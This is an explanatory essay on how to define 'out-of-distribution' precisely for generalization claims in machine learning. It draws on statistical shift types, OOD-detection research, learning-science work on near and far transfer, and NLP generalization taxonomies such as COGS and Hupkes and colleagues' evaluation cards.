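# Defining out-of-distribution precisely: dimensions for generalization claims, drawn from research on near and far transfer

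## What "out-of-distribution" means in statistics and what it leaves unsaid

In machine learning, test data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different probability distribution than the training data. Researchers use the term when asking whether what a model learned holds beyond its training examples. Most models eventually need to generalize in this way because, for example, hospitals buy new scanners and customers change how they write. But calling a test out-of-distribution doesn't specify how the test data differ from the training data.

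Suppose a model learned to add from written sums of two numbers with up to three digits each, such as 482 + 137. The claim that it adds numbers out of distribution could mean that it also adds eight-digit numbers, that it adds four numbers after seeing only pairs, or that it adds numbers written as words. It could also mean that the model totals a restaurant bill without an instruction to add. The claim would still be literally true if the test contained the same sums as the training data in different proportions, say with more of the large ones. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

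### The standard definition

A training distribution is the assumed source of the training examples, and it gives every possible example a probability. Each example pairs an input x with its correct output y. For the adder, x might be "482 + 137" and y "619". If the builder of the training set picks both numbers at random from 0 to 999, each of the million possible pairs of numbers has a probability of one in a million, and any problem that adds a four-digit number has a probability of zero.

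Statistical learning theory usually starts from the assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Independent" means that drawing one example does not change the odds for the next. "Identically distributed" means that every example, in training and in testing, comes from the same distribution. A lot rests on this. Nobody can measure a model's average error over all the examples that might ever turn up, which statisticians call the true risk. What they can measure is the empirical risk, the average over the n examples they have:

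R(f) = (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the model and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the empirical risk of any fixed model approaches its true risk as n grows, so a low error rate on a large fresh sample is good evidence of a low error rate on later data.

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the usual definition for when the assumption fails. Test data are in-distribution if the joint distribution p(x, y), the probability of each input together with each output, is the same in training and test, and OOD otherwise. They add that a model trained in the ordinary way will perform poorly on OOD data, but this doesn't follow. Good performance is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reports both outcomes for language classifiers tested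 on data that were OOD by this definition. A model trained to judge sentiment on one set of film reviews scored 93.8% on reviews of that kind and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Another model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 90.1% to 67.5% on a different dataset for the same task.

### Which part of the distribution moves

The joint distribution splits into two factors:

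p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), describes how often each input occurs. The second, p(y|x), is the probability of each output given the input. For addition, the second factor assigns probability 1 to the one correct answer.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. A clear example is a model that learned addition from numbers up to 999 and is then tested on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999, where the same rule applies to new inputs. Tamang and colleagues use the example of a classifier that learned from pictures of dogs on grass and is then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog."

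Label shift uses the other way of splitting the joint distribution, p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y). The mix of outputs, p(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each output, p(x|y), stays the same. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) describes a test of this sort, which samples film reviews so that 80% are positive. In an invented example, the phrase "not bad" occurs in 6% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones. If the training data has equal numbers of both, 60% of the reviews with that phrase are positive, but with an 80/20 mix, 86% are. So label shift can change p(y|x) too.

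The remaining case is a direct change in p(y|x), which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls concept shift. Imagine that the adder's users start asking about hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 is now 2. The inputs can be exactly the ones in the training data. A model that goes on answering 14 has learned addition perfectly well and gets every such question wrong. (If the question mentions a clock, the input has changed as well, and a capable model has something to go on. Whether this counts as a change in the rule or in the inputs depends on how much of the situation the researcher includes in x.)

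The formulas are precise, but researchers apply their names loosely. Tamang and colleagues, for example, define "semantic shift" as any change in p(y|x), and illustrate it with a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar images, defines it as a change in p(y) large enough that new classes appear. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, it is a change in some hidden factor, instruction or mechanism that the input may not clearly show.

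Papers also define "OOD" differently. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines it by the inputs alone, so the clock questions would not be OOD if the sums were the same. *COOkeD* counts inputs as in-distribution whenever there is no semantic shift, so the dog in the raincoat is in-distribution under this definition but OOD under the first. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some researchers reserve the term for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain.

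### Farquhar and Gal's objection

Agreeing on the joint distribution would not solve the problem. Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize that standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They worry that because the term is ambiguous, people may believe they have made progress on OOD data without realizing that the progress holds only in limited cases.

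The definition allows this because two distributions differ if they assign different probabilities to even one event. Suppose a model is trained to add three-digit numbers, and half of its training sums begin with an even number. A test in which 51% of the sums begin with an even number is OOD, and so is a test with twenty-digit numbers. Success on the first test is no reason to expect success on the second, yet an abstract could report either result as OOD generalization. A measure such as total variation distance would show how much each test distribution differs from the training distribution, but not in what way.

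The definition also applies to whole distributions, while people often want to apply it to single inputs. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) explains why a low probability density under the training distribution does not reliably show that an input is OOD. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has its highest density at the center, but nearly all samples land in a thin shell about 32 units away. A point at the exact center therefore has a higher density than practically any training example, even though the training set contains nothing like it.

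Farquhar and Gal replace the single notion of OOD data with four types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. Plausible examples of each appear in other researchers' experiments.

- **Transformed distributions** result from altering the training data. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the researchers put typos into a chosen share of the words in TinyStories, a collection of machine-written stories. A model that had learned only from the clean stories would have seen essentially no typos before.
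- **Related distributions** come from a different source that has something in common with the training data. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) collected such cases in the benchmark WILDS, which covers shifts that occur in real use, in tasks from tumor identification to wildlife monitoring. A tumor classifier that moves to a new hospital is typical.
- **Complement distributions** cover what the training distribution leaves out. One experiment in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* uses the five most frequent categories of a news collection for training and treats the other 36 as OOD.
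- **Synthetic distributions** are manufactured data. *ICONIC-444* (2026), an image dataset for detection research, comes with 25 kinds of artificial test image, 500 of each. One kind shuffles the color channels of ordinary in-distribution images, which would pass just as well for a transformation, so the borders between the types are not sharp.

These types are more informative than a bare "OOD". Someone who reads "complement", for example, will not expect typos. But the types describe where the test data came from better than they describe what changed. For a model that learned addition from numbers up to 999, the complement includes four-digit numbers, forty-digit numbers, fractions and sums in Roman numerals, which require very different abilities.

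Farquhar and Gal also provide a template for stating the scope of the distribution shift that researchers considered. This is probably the more useful half of their proposal, because a stated scope limits what anyone can infer from a good result. The scope of the TinyStories experiment is unusually clear, since a known percentage of words each contain a single typo that doesn't change the word's length. Good performance there would be evidence about typos of that sort, but not about slang or stories on unfamiliar subjects.

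### Near-OOD and far-OOD in detection research

A separate line of research studies whether a system can detect that an input is unlike its training data, so that it can decline to answer or call a person. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use "near-OOD" for inputs from the same domain as the training data but from different classes, and "far-OOD" for inputs from another domain. For example, a question about an account balance is near-OOD for a system trained on bank customers' requests to transfer money, and "Who was the first American in space?" is far-OOD for a system trained on film reviews.

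Liu and colleagues tested detectors built on the LLaMA language models, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random foreign input as more foreign than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Without fine-tuning, a simple detector that compares the models' internal representations of sentences scored at least 0.99 on far-OOD inputs at every size. It scored 0.891 on near-OOD banking requests with the smallest model and 0.956 with the largest.

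Papers also draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD images differ only in class, while far-OOD images also look markedly different. *ICONIC-444* adds an "extreme-OOD" category beyond far-OOD, made up of images from well-known general collections such as ImageNet. Many researchers have simply picked a second dataset and declared it OOD. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, doubt that this has much practical relevance and argue that the cases of interest are those that differ in meaning, for a specified context. A detector might do well at separating two arbitrary datasets by picking up on image quality or cropping.

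Near- and far-OOD are different from near and far transfer, which are learning scientists' terms for applying something learned to a similar or a dissimilar situation. Far-OOD inputs tend to be easier to detect than near-OOD ones, while far transfer is usually harder to achieve than near transfer. A detector can also do its job by flagging every four-digit sum without computing any of them.

It is also unclear whether the popular detectors detect OOD inputs at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that methods built on ordinary classifiers check either whether the model's internal features for an input lie far from those it computed in training, or whether the model is unsure which label to assign. Neither tests whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier for cats and dogs doesn't have to learn what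 distinguishes airplanes from both, so it may confidently label an airplane "dog" yet be unsure about a blurry image of an ordinary cat. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a standard feature-based detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They don't think larger models or better scoring rules will fix this, because the classifier's training never required it to learn the relevant distinctions.

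A detector's success depends on the kind of shift. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares a detector based on how improbable a text is with one based on the classifier's confidence. When the shift was from film reviews to Yelp reviews, the probability-based detector scored 0.987 and the confidence-based one 0.575. When the out-of-distribution inputs were news stories from unseen categories, the confidence-based detector did better, scoring 0.789 against 0.602. The paper therefore calls for researchers to define OOD explicitly whenever they compare detectors.

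### What a usable definition must specify

A claim about out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization first has to specify the training distribution. This is easy for a small adder and hard for a large language model, whose training text may contain almost anything. *At the Edge of Understanding* uses the TinyStories setup for this reason, and *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) says that a mathematical characterization of OOD data for natural language "remains elusive". *OODBench* (2026) finds the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data similarly ill-defined for models that combine images and text, because nobody can list the categories in their training data.

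A usable definition must state what differs between training and test, by how much, and what stays the same, including whether the rule linking inputs to outputs has changed. It must also state what the model should do with the new inputs, such as solve them or flag them as unfamiliar. For the adder, the claim might be that a model trained from scratch on sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999, written in digits, gives the correct total for two numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 in the same notation. This is much narrower than "the model adds numbers out of distribution", and another researcher could check it.

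## How learning scientists classify near and far transfer

Psychologists and education researchers have studied for more than a century when learning something in one situation helps a person in another. They call this transfer, and describe it as near or far depending on how similar the two situations are. A student who learns to add fractions in class and then passes a test on fractions shows near transfer, while one who uses fractions to adjust a recipe at home shows farther transfer. The kitchen differs from the classroom in its location, its purpose and the absence of a teacher. The term "far transfer" doesn't specify which of these differences the student coped with, just as "out-of-distribution" doesn't specify which differences a model coped with.

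### Identical elements and the radiation problem

In the nineteenth century, many educators believed in formal discipline, the idea that studying a hard subject such as Latin strengthens the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) tested this kind of belief by having people practice tasks such as estimating the areas of rectangles, then giving them similar tasks with other shapes and sizes. Practice helped much less than formal discipline would suggest. They explained that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that both require the same specific facts or skills, which they called identical elements. For example, learning to add helps with multiplication because multiplying involves a lot of adding.

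This theory doesn't specify what counts as an element. Judd (1908) had boys throw darts at a target under water, where the bending of light shifts the target's apparent position. Boys who had learned about refraction did no better at first, but they adjusted faster when the depth of the water changed. If a general principle such as refraction counts as an element, the theory is compatible with this result and nearly any other.

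Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed that people may not transfer a solution from one problem to another even when it works for both. In their puzzle, a doctor must treat a stomach tumor with rays. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in their path, and weak rays would harm neither. The answer is to send many weak rays from different directions so that they converge on the tumor. Some people first read a story about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road to a fortress, so he divides it into small groups that arrive by different roads at the same time. In these early experiments, roughly 10% of people found the convergence solution without the story, 30% after reading it, and 75% after also getting a hint that it might help.

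The hint added nothing about rays or tumors, so most of the people who failed without it already had the knowledge they needed but didn't think to use it. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, separates three steps that can each go wrong: recognizing that earlier knowledge is relevant, recalling it accurately, and applying it to the new case. An experimenter who gives a hint mostly tests the last two steps.

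### Transfer between algebra and physics

Bassok and Holyoak (1989), in *Interdomain Transfer Between Isomorphic Topics in Algebra and Physics*, compared two school topics that use the same mathematics. One is the arithmetic progression, a series of numbers that rises by a constant amount:

aₙ = a₁ + (n − 1)d

Here a₁ is the first number, d is the constant increase and aₙ is the nth number. A child who gets a weekly allowance of 50 cents from her sixth birthday, and a raise of 25 cents on every later birthday, will get $2.75 a week from her fifteenth. The other topic is motion with constant acceleration. A body that moves at 0.50 meters per second and gains 0.25 meters per second every second will reach 2.75 meters per second after nine seconds. Initial speed corresponds to the first number, and acceleration corresponds to the constant increase.

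In the first experiment, six mathematically able ninth-graders studied a chapter on arithmetic progressions and six studied a chapter on accelerated motion. They all continued until they could solve every problem in their chapter's test. The next day, each student got three problems from the topic they had not studied, without being told that the topics were related. The algebra students used their new formulas on 13 of the 18 physics problems (72%). The physics students used theirs on only 2 of the 18 algebra problems, both solved by the same student.

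When Bassok and Holyoak went back to physics problems at the end of the session, the physics students applied their formulas to 16 of 18, which suggests that they had not simply learned less. This check matters because people have traced a number of supposed transfer failures to poor initial learning, as Bransford and Schwartz (1999) warn in *Rethinking Transfer*.

Bassok and Holyoak think the difference comes from what each chapter taught students about when to use the formulas. Algebra books use neutral symbols and apply them to savings, metal rods and rows of seats, so students learn to look for any quantity that increases steadily. Physics books tie the formulas to speed, time and their units. The students' comments as they worked fit this account. The algebra students treated the physics problems as routine. The one physics student who made the connection had to work it out piece by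 piece. In a problem about the diameter of a growing tree, the student did this by deciding that the starting diameter was "like the beginning speed".

Two further experiments examined when algebra training carries over to physics. It still did when all the worked examples came from a single subject, such as money, so varied examples were not necessary. But it carried over less well when the physics problems came in the middle of a discussion of motion.

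The asymmetry also depends on what one measures. Both groups answered 94% of the transfer problems correctly, because slower methods, such as adding the increase again and again, also work. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would therefore have found no difference between the groups. But on the one problem that asked for the sum of a whole series, the physics students took 3.89 minutes on average, compared with 2.07 for the algebra students on its physics counterpart. Twelve students is a very small sample, though an earlier classroom study by Bassok and Holyoak found the same pattern, with 72% use of the algebra method on physics problems and none in the other direction.

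### Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, think that researchers couldn't settle for a century whether results were evidence for or against far transfer because they didn't specify the dimensions along which transfer can occur, and so ended up comparing "apples and oranges". They propose nine dimensions. Three describe the content, which is what the learner carries over, and six describe the context, which is when and where the learner acquires it and uses it.

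| Dimension | Levels | Example at the first level or near it | Example at the last level or near it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | procedure; representation; principle or heuristic | following the steps of long division | asking whether a sample is large enough to trust |
| Performance change | speed; accuracy; approach | finishing the same kind of sum faster | using a formula instead of counting up |
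| Memory demands | execute only; recognize and execute; recall, recognize and execute | using a formula that the teacher points to | thinking of the formula without a prompt |
| Knowledge domain | mouse vs. rat; biology vs. botany; biology vs. economics; science vs. history; science vs. art | from plant biochemistry to biodiversity | from plant biochemistry to a painting |
| Physical context | same room at school; different room at school; school vs. research lab; school vs. home; school vs. the beach | an exam in the usual classroom | a question that comes up on vacation |
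| Temporal context | same session; next day; weeks later; months later; years later | a test five minutes after the lesson | a problem at work ten years after the lesson |
| Functional context | both clearly academic; both academic but one not an evaluation; academic vs. filling in tax forms; academic vs. informal questionnaire; academic vs. at play | from a fractions exercise to a fractions exam | from a fractions exercise to a card game |
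| Social context | both individual; individual vs. pair; individual vs. small group; individual vs. large group; individual vs. society | studying alone, then taking an exam alone | studying alone, then helping a whole town plan for floods |
| Modality | both written, same format; both written, multiple choice vs. essay; book learning vs. oral exam; lecture vs. wine tasting; lecture vs. wood carving | from one short-answer quiz to another | from a lecture on wood to carving it |

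"Near" and "far" fit the six context dimensions best. The content dimensions describe what kind of transfer a study looks for, and their levels range roughly from specific transfer with a lot of support to general transfer without help. Some researchers also apply the labels to content. Opitz and Kubik (2024), in *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, call it near transfer when a learner retrieves something because of superficial features and far transfer when the learner works out and applies a general principle.

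Bassok and Holyoak's first experiment is a good example to classify using the table. The learned skill was a procedure, together with some idea of when to use it. The main measure of performance change was approach, since the question was whether students used the formulas, but Bassok and Holyoak also recorded accuracy and speed. Memory demands were at their highest because students had to recall the formula and recognize that it applied, without a hint. The knowledge domain changed from algebra to physics or the reverse, which is probably a little farther than biology to botany. The delay was one day. The remaining context dimensions changed little, as the students worked individually on written word problems both times, for an academic purpose and presumably in much the same surroundings.

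So this was a moderate change of knowledge domain under demanding memory conditions, with nearly everything else held constant. That description is more useful than "far transfer", and it makes the comparison with Gick and Holyoak clearer. Their hint reduced the memory demands without changing how far apart the two problems were in subject matter. Two papers, one reporting only the 75% and the other only the 30%, could appear to contradict each other about the same materials.

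The knowledge-domain dimension assigns both groups the same distance, because algebra is as far from physics as physics is from algebra, so it can't explain why they behaved so differently. The groups seem to have learned different content, since the algebra students had learned a more general rule for when the formulas apply. But an outside observer would struggle to tell this from the chapters without a theory of what students learn from them.

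### Why no single number measures far transfer

Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. Such an estimate averages the difference between trained and control groups, measured in standard deviations, across many experiments. Each experiment tests one combination of positions on the dimensions, so the average depends on which combinations researchers happened to choose.

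Suppose that training has an effect of 0.6 when only the room changes and no effect when the subject also changes. A review that covers eight studies of the first kind and two of the second, all equally large, would report an average effect of 0.48. A review with the proportions reversed would report 0.12. Both averages would be correct, but neither would match the effect found in any of the studies.

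Six context dimensions with five levels each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and adding three content dimensions with three levels each raises the total to 421,875. Most of these combinations aren't worth testing, but their number makes it easy to believe Barnett and Ceci's report that there is substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions and none yet under others that are critical for many key questions.

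The levels also have an order but no unit. There is no reason to think that the step from "same session" to "next day" equals the step from "months later" to "years later", or that either equals a move from school to the beach, so adding up the levels into a total distance would be meaningless. Even the order is open to dispute. To some people, an informal questionnaire looks more like a school test than a tax form does.

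An order does allow limited comparisons. If one test is at least as far as another on every context dimension, and farther on at least one, it is reasonable to call it the farther test overall. An exam in another room next month is farther than the same exam in the same room tomorrow. But an exam in the same room next year and an exam at home tomorrow can't be ranked this way, because each is farther on one dimension and nearer on another. *Transfer* works through a realistic mixed case, in which a student learns basic genetics in a biology course and later talks with a relative about whether her baby will have brown eyes. This is fairly near in knowledge domain, time and social context, and much farther in place, purpose and modality. There is no good answer to whether it is near or far transfer overall, and nobody really needs one, since a teacher who wants to know what went wrong can look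 at the dimensions one at a time.

To tell which dimension hinders transfer, researchers have to vary the dimensions one at a time. Didau (2016), in *The trouble with transfer*, mentions research on street children who did complex arithmetic when selling goods but couldn't answer equivalent problems in a school setting. The purpose and the place changed together, and possibly the modality too, so the result doesn't show which change caused the children's difficulty.

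### Detterman's case that transfer is rare

The psychologist Douglas Detterman thought that transfer hardly ever happens, which would make an elaborate classification of it a waste of effort. Econlib (2011), an economics blog, quotes the practical advice in "The Case for the Prosecution", his 1993 chapter in the book *Transfer on Trial*: "if you want people to learn something, teach it to them."

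A good deal of evidence supports his view. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017) cites several meta-analyses of music lessons and working-memory training, which people have promoted as ways to raise general ability or school achievement. The overall effects were near zero when the comparison was with an active control group, whose members did some other activity instead of nothing. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024), which covers perceptual and cognitive training for athletes, similarly describes near transfer as very common and far transfer as very rare. Sceptics can also discount successes that depend on a hint, arguing that a person who uses a story after an experimenter recommends it is mostly following advice.

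I think this evidence should persuade anyone who hopes to make children better at everything by teaching them chess.

It is much weaker evidence about transfer in general. Music lessons and working-memory training are meant to improve a broad capacity, whereas the algebra students applied a specific formula in a new subject, and all six did so without a hint.

The papers that call far transfer rare also don't share a definition of it. The chess paper counts transfer from geometry to calculus as near. In the paper on athletes, the example of near transfer is a team that reviews game videos and gets better at reviewing similar videos, while better play on the field counts as far transfer. By that stricter standard, transfer from geometry to calculus would be fairly far. Claims that far transfer is rare mean little unless they use the same boundary between near and far.

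Some successes also involve several large changes of context. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) telephoned students who were taking a statistics course and asked them questions in what was presented as an opinion survey about sports. Students called late in the term gave more statistical explanations than those called early, even though the survey differed from the course in knowledge domain, place, purpose and modality. DeLoache, Simcock and Marzolf, in *Transfer by Very Young Children in the Symbolic Retrieval Task*, found that two-and-a-half-year-olds did better on a hard task with symbols after experience with an easier one, even in a very different setting and after a long delay. They cite Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy to argue that the context gave the children relatively little support.

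Detterman's advice is still sensible when a teacher knows exactly what students will need, because few approaches work better than teaching it directly. But as Bassok and Holyoak point out, people often cannot foresee when knowledge will be useful, and then teaching has to rely partly on transfer.

### Who decides what is similar

A more serious problem for the taxonomy is that competent people assign its levels differently. In an experiment by Butler (2010), students learned how the wings of bats differ from those of birds and later answered a question about how an aircraft modeled on a bat's wing would differ from a traditional one. Carpenter (2012), in *Testing Enhances the Transfer of Learning*, presents this as transfer across knowledge domains, with questions that differed "quite dramatically" in their surface details. *Transfer* also uses Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy but calls the same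 step relatively near in knowledge domain.

*Transfer* contrasts Butler's success with a failure by Wooldridge and colleagues (2014), whose students had to transfer what they learned about one concept to another in the same section of a textbook chapter on evolution. It classes this as much farther transfer than the step from bats to aircraft, and attributes the different outcomes to that difference in distance. This may be partly right, since the two evolution concepts shared a topic but one didn't supply the answer to the other. But the explanation risks being circular, because reviewers who already know which students succeeded can always find a sense in which the successful transfer was nearer.

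Opitz and Kubik's own experiment shows how much room the classification leaves for judgment. Participants saw 70 correct sentences in an invented language with fourteen words, and then judged whether 90 new sentences followed its grammar. Opitz and Kubik class this as far transfer because both the content and the knowledge domain differed considerably from the original learning. The claim about content is reasonable, since participants had to apply the rules to new sentences. But the language and its grammar were the same, so it is hard to see how the domain differed. In research on computerized brain training, *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* (2020) identifies no official method for telling near outcomes from far ones and uses general guidelines instead.

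Better instructions for raters might reduce these disagreements, but they wouldn't answer the objection that the rater is the wrong person to ask. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) found that experts tended to sort physics problems by the principles needed to solve them, while novices relied more on surface features. Two problems about falling weights might therefore seem much more alike to a novice than to an expert. The education researcher Joanne Lobato has argued on similar grounds that researchers should look for the connections learners actually make, including ones that lead to wrong answers. On this view, learner-perceived similarity, or how alike two situations seem to the learner, is what predicts transfer.

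This probably explains why transfer happens. The algebra students seem to have recognized another steadily increasing quantity, while most of the physics students saw nothing familiar. But perceived similarity can't replace a description of the two situations that is independent of the learner. If the only evidence that a learner found them similar is that transfer occurred, then "people transfer between situations they perceive as similar" explains nothing. Researchers would have to measure the perception separately, say by asking learners to sort the problems before solving them. And a school that wants to know whether its students can use their algebra in a physics class still needs to describe the class in a way that doesn't depend on how each student sees it.

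Another objection is that the context categories rest on surface features. The place or subject can change ("school vs. home", "science vs. history") while everything that matters to the solution stays the same. For example, arithmetic progressions and constant acceleration belong to different subjects but have the same structure. Conversely, Bassok and Holyoak cite work in which beginning algebra students couldn't solve even a slightly altered version of an example problem, although the subject hadn't changed. The taxonomy has no separate context dimension for the relations among the quantities in a problem.

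A description of transfer should include surface features because they affect whether people recall relevant knowledge. Holyoak and Koh (1987) found that both surface content and underlying structure influence whether a new problem reminds someone of an old one. Neither should be used as a proxy for the other. Bassok and Holyoak treat surface content, structure and context separately, and this distinction also matters for models.

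### Preparation for later learning

All the experiments so far test what people can do with knowledge they already have. Bransford and Schwartz object to relying on this kind of test, which they call sequestered problem solving because it shuts people off from books, colleagues and the chance to try something and revise it. They propose asking how well earlier learning prepares people to learn something new, which they call preparation for future learning.

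In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students were asked to devise a plan to protect bald eagles. Neither group produced an adequate plan, so a conventional test would suggest that the college students' additional years of schooling had transferred very little. But when both groups listed questions they would want to research, the fifth-graders asked mostly about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked more about ecosystems and what eagles depend on. Those questions would probably have led the college students to a better plan if they had had the time and resources to research them.

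Testing whether earlier learning helps people with their next lesson can detect benefits that an ordinary transfer test misses. It also helps explain why experts on transfer disagree so much. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, by Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, describes a literature in which some researchers find transfer very hard to demonstrate and others find it everywhere once they know where to look. Some of them test whether people can answer correctly without help, while others test whether people learn the next lesson more easily.

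However, a test that includes learning opportunities is harder to interpret. If two groups learn from the same new lesson and one then does better, the earlier training may have helped, but the size of the benefit depends on the lesson. A very clear lesson could bring both groups to the same level and hide the benefit, and a very poor one might help nobody. So a researcher who measures preparation for later learning has to report what help people received during the test as carefully as what they learned before it. Barnett and Ceci's memory-demands dimension covers only a small part of this. It distinguishes a learner who gets a prompt from one who doesn't, but has no level for a learner who gets a textbook and an afternoon to read it.

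## Stating which training the test is compared with

Bassok and Holyoak knew which chapter each student had studied, so they had a good idea of which problems would be new. Researchers who test a large language model usually know much less about what it was trained on. The model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then often fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, and may add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The prompt can also contain worked examples. A test may be very similar to the data from one of these sources and look nothing like the data from another.

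The first step in stating a generalization claim is to name the reference training, which is the stage and body of training against which the test counts as new. It is the first field of the claim record, a short form for stating a claim field by field. Without it, readers can't tell which distribution the test is supposed to be outside.

### New to fine-tuning, familiar from pretraining

In the benchmark *COGS* (2020), by Kim and Linzen, a model has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The generalization set uses combinations of words and grammatical roles that never occur in the training set. For example, "hedgehog" might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test.

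Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained six kinds of model on COGS. Five scored above 99% on ordinary test sentences. On the generalization set, a transformer trained only on COGS scored 56.1%. T5 and BART, which had first been pretrained on large text collections, scored 82.9% and 78.6%.

T5 had very probably read many sentences with hedgehogs as objects before it saw any of COGS, so its scores may not show that pretraining makes models better at combining familiar parts in new ways. In *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022) checked whether this exposure matters by replacing the held-back words with novel strings or novel embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. T5's scores fell. Sun and colleagues also found that replacing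 the words sharply lowered the scores of pretrained models but not of models without pretraining.

Exposure to the words is probably not the whole explanation. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, still did significantly better than models trained from scratch. Code does, however, contain a lot of English in its comments and variable names. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made the results worse.

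T5's score of 82.9% is good evidence that, after fine-tuning on COGS, it can handle words in roles they never have in the COGS training set. The score is much weaker evidence that T5 can handle words in roles they never had in any of its training data, including the pretraining data.

### The taxonomy of Hupkes and colleagues

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) presents the fullest scheme for describing such experiments. The scheme has five axes and covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

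| Axis | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | why the researchers test generalization | practical (where can people use the model?); cognitive (does it generalize like a human?); intrinsic (did it learn the task as intended?); fairness |
| Generalization type | what kind of generalization they test | compositional; structural; across tasks; across languages; across domains; robustness to accidental patterns in the training data |
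| Shift type | which part of the distribution changes | covariate; label; full (both parts); assumed (nobody checked); multiple |
| Shift source | where the difference comes from | naturally different collections; a natural collection split on purpose; one natural and one constructed set; entirely generated data |
| Shift locus | which stages of training and testing they compare | training and test; fine-tuning data and its test; pretraining and later training; pretraining and test; multiple |

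"Label shift" here means concept shift, a change in p(y|x), rather than a change in the mix of outputs.

The locus axis, which records where the shift lies, is the closest to reference training. If a researcher fine-tunes a model on short sentences and tests it on long ones, the shift lies between the fine-tuning data and the test. If someone prompts a pretrained model with an unusual question, the shift lies between the pretraining data and the test.

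Hupkes and colleagues also provide an evaluation card, a small grid that lists the values on all five axes. Authors mark each of their experiments on the grid with a symbol and print the card in their paper, so readers can quickly see what sort of experiment each one was. For T5 on COGS, the marks would include compositional generalization, covariate shift, entirely generated data and the fine-tuning locus.

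The same card would be correct whether or not T5's earlier training included "hedgehog" as an object, because the locus records which datasets the researchers compared. They have to report separately whether an earlier stage already covered the test. The card also has no separate place for reinforcement learning, although Hupkes and colleagues say that the scheme extends to any number of training stages. They acknowledge that the scheme doesn't record how large a shift is.

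Other schemes are less useful on this point. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification*, sort problems into variation in the data and misleading features that a model has learned. Their formal definition compares one training distribution with one test distribution, so it does not cover the hedgehog problem. They also call a model OOD when it performs significantly worse on the shifted data, which means that no result could count as successful OOD generalization.

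### What 619 experiments compared

Hupkes and colleagues used their taxonomy to classify 619 experiments from 449 papers. All the papers came from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, and had some form of the word "generalization" in their title or abstract.

Most of the experiments looked for a shift between training and test data or between fine-tuning and test data. Far fewer considered pretraining. The vast majority of experiments involved covariate shift, and almost half used naturally different collections of text. More than 30% tested generalization across domains, the most common type. Only 3% of the studies were motivated by fairness, though the keyword search may have missed some.

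In a relatively large number of studies, researchers claimed to test generalization but merely assumed a shift, without examining how the test data related to the training data. Such studies had become more common over the previous five years and mostly involved models tested directly after pretraining. Hupkes and colleagues attribute the trend to ever larger training datasets, many of them secret, and consider it a step in the wrong direction.

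The review ends in 2022. Since then, it has become routine to prompt models whose training data nobody outside the company that built them can inspect, so the share of assumed shifts is probably higher now.

### Options when the pretraining data are out of reach

A researcher who can't inspect the pretraining data can avoid the problem by **training a model from scratch**. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer on strings such as "aabb" and "aaabbb". Every string had equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a ever followed a b. The researchers then gave the model beginnings such as "abaa", in which an a does follow a b, and which therefore had a probability of exactly zero in training. The model still completed 43.7% of them with equal numbers of a's and b's. These prompts were certainly new, as were those in a later study that trained models on letter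 transformations. But a result from a small model trained on two letters may not hold for a model trained on much of the web, and repeating the experiment at that scale would be extremely expensive.

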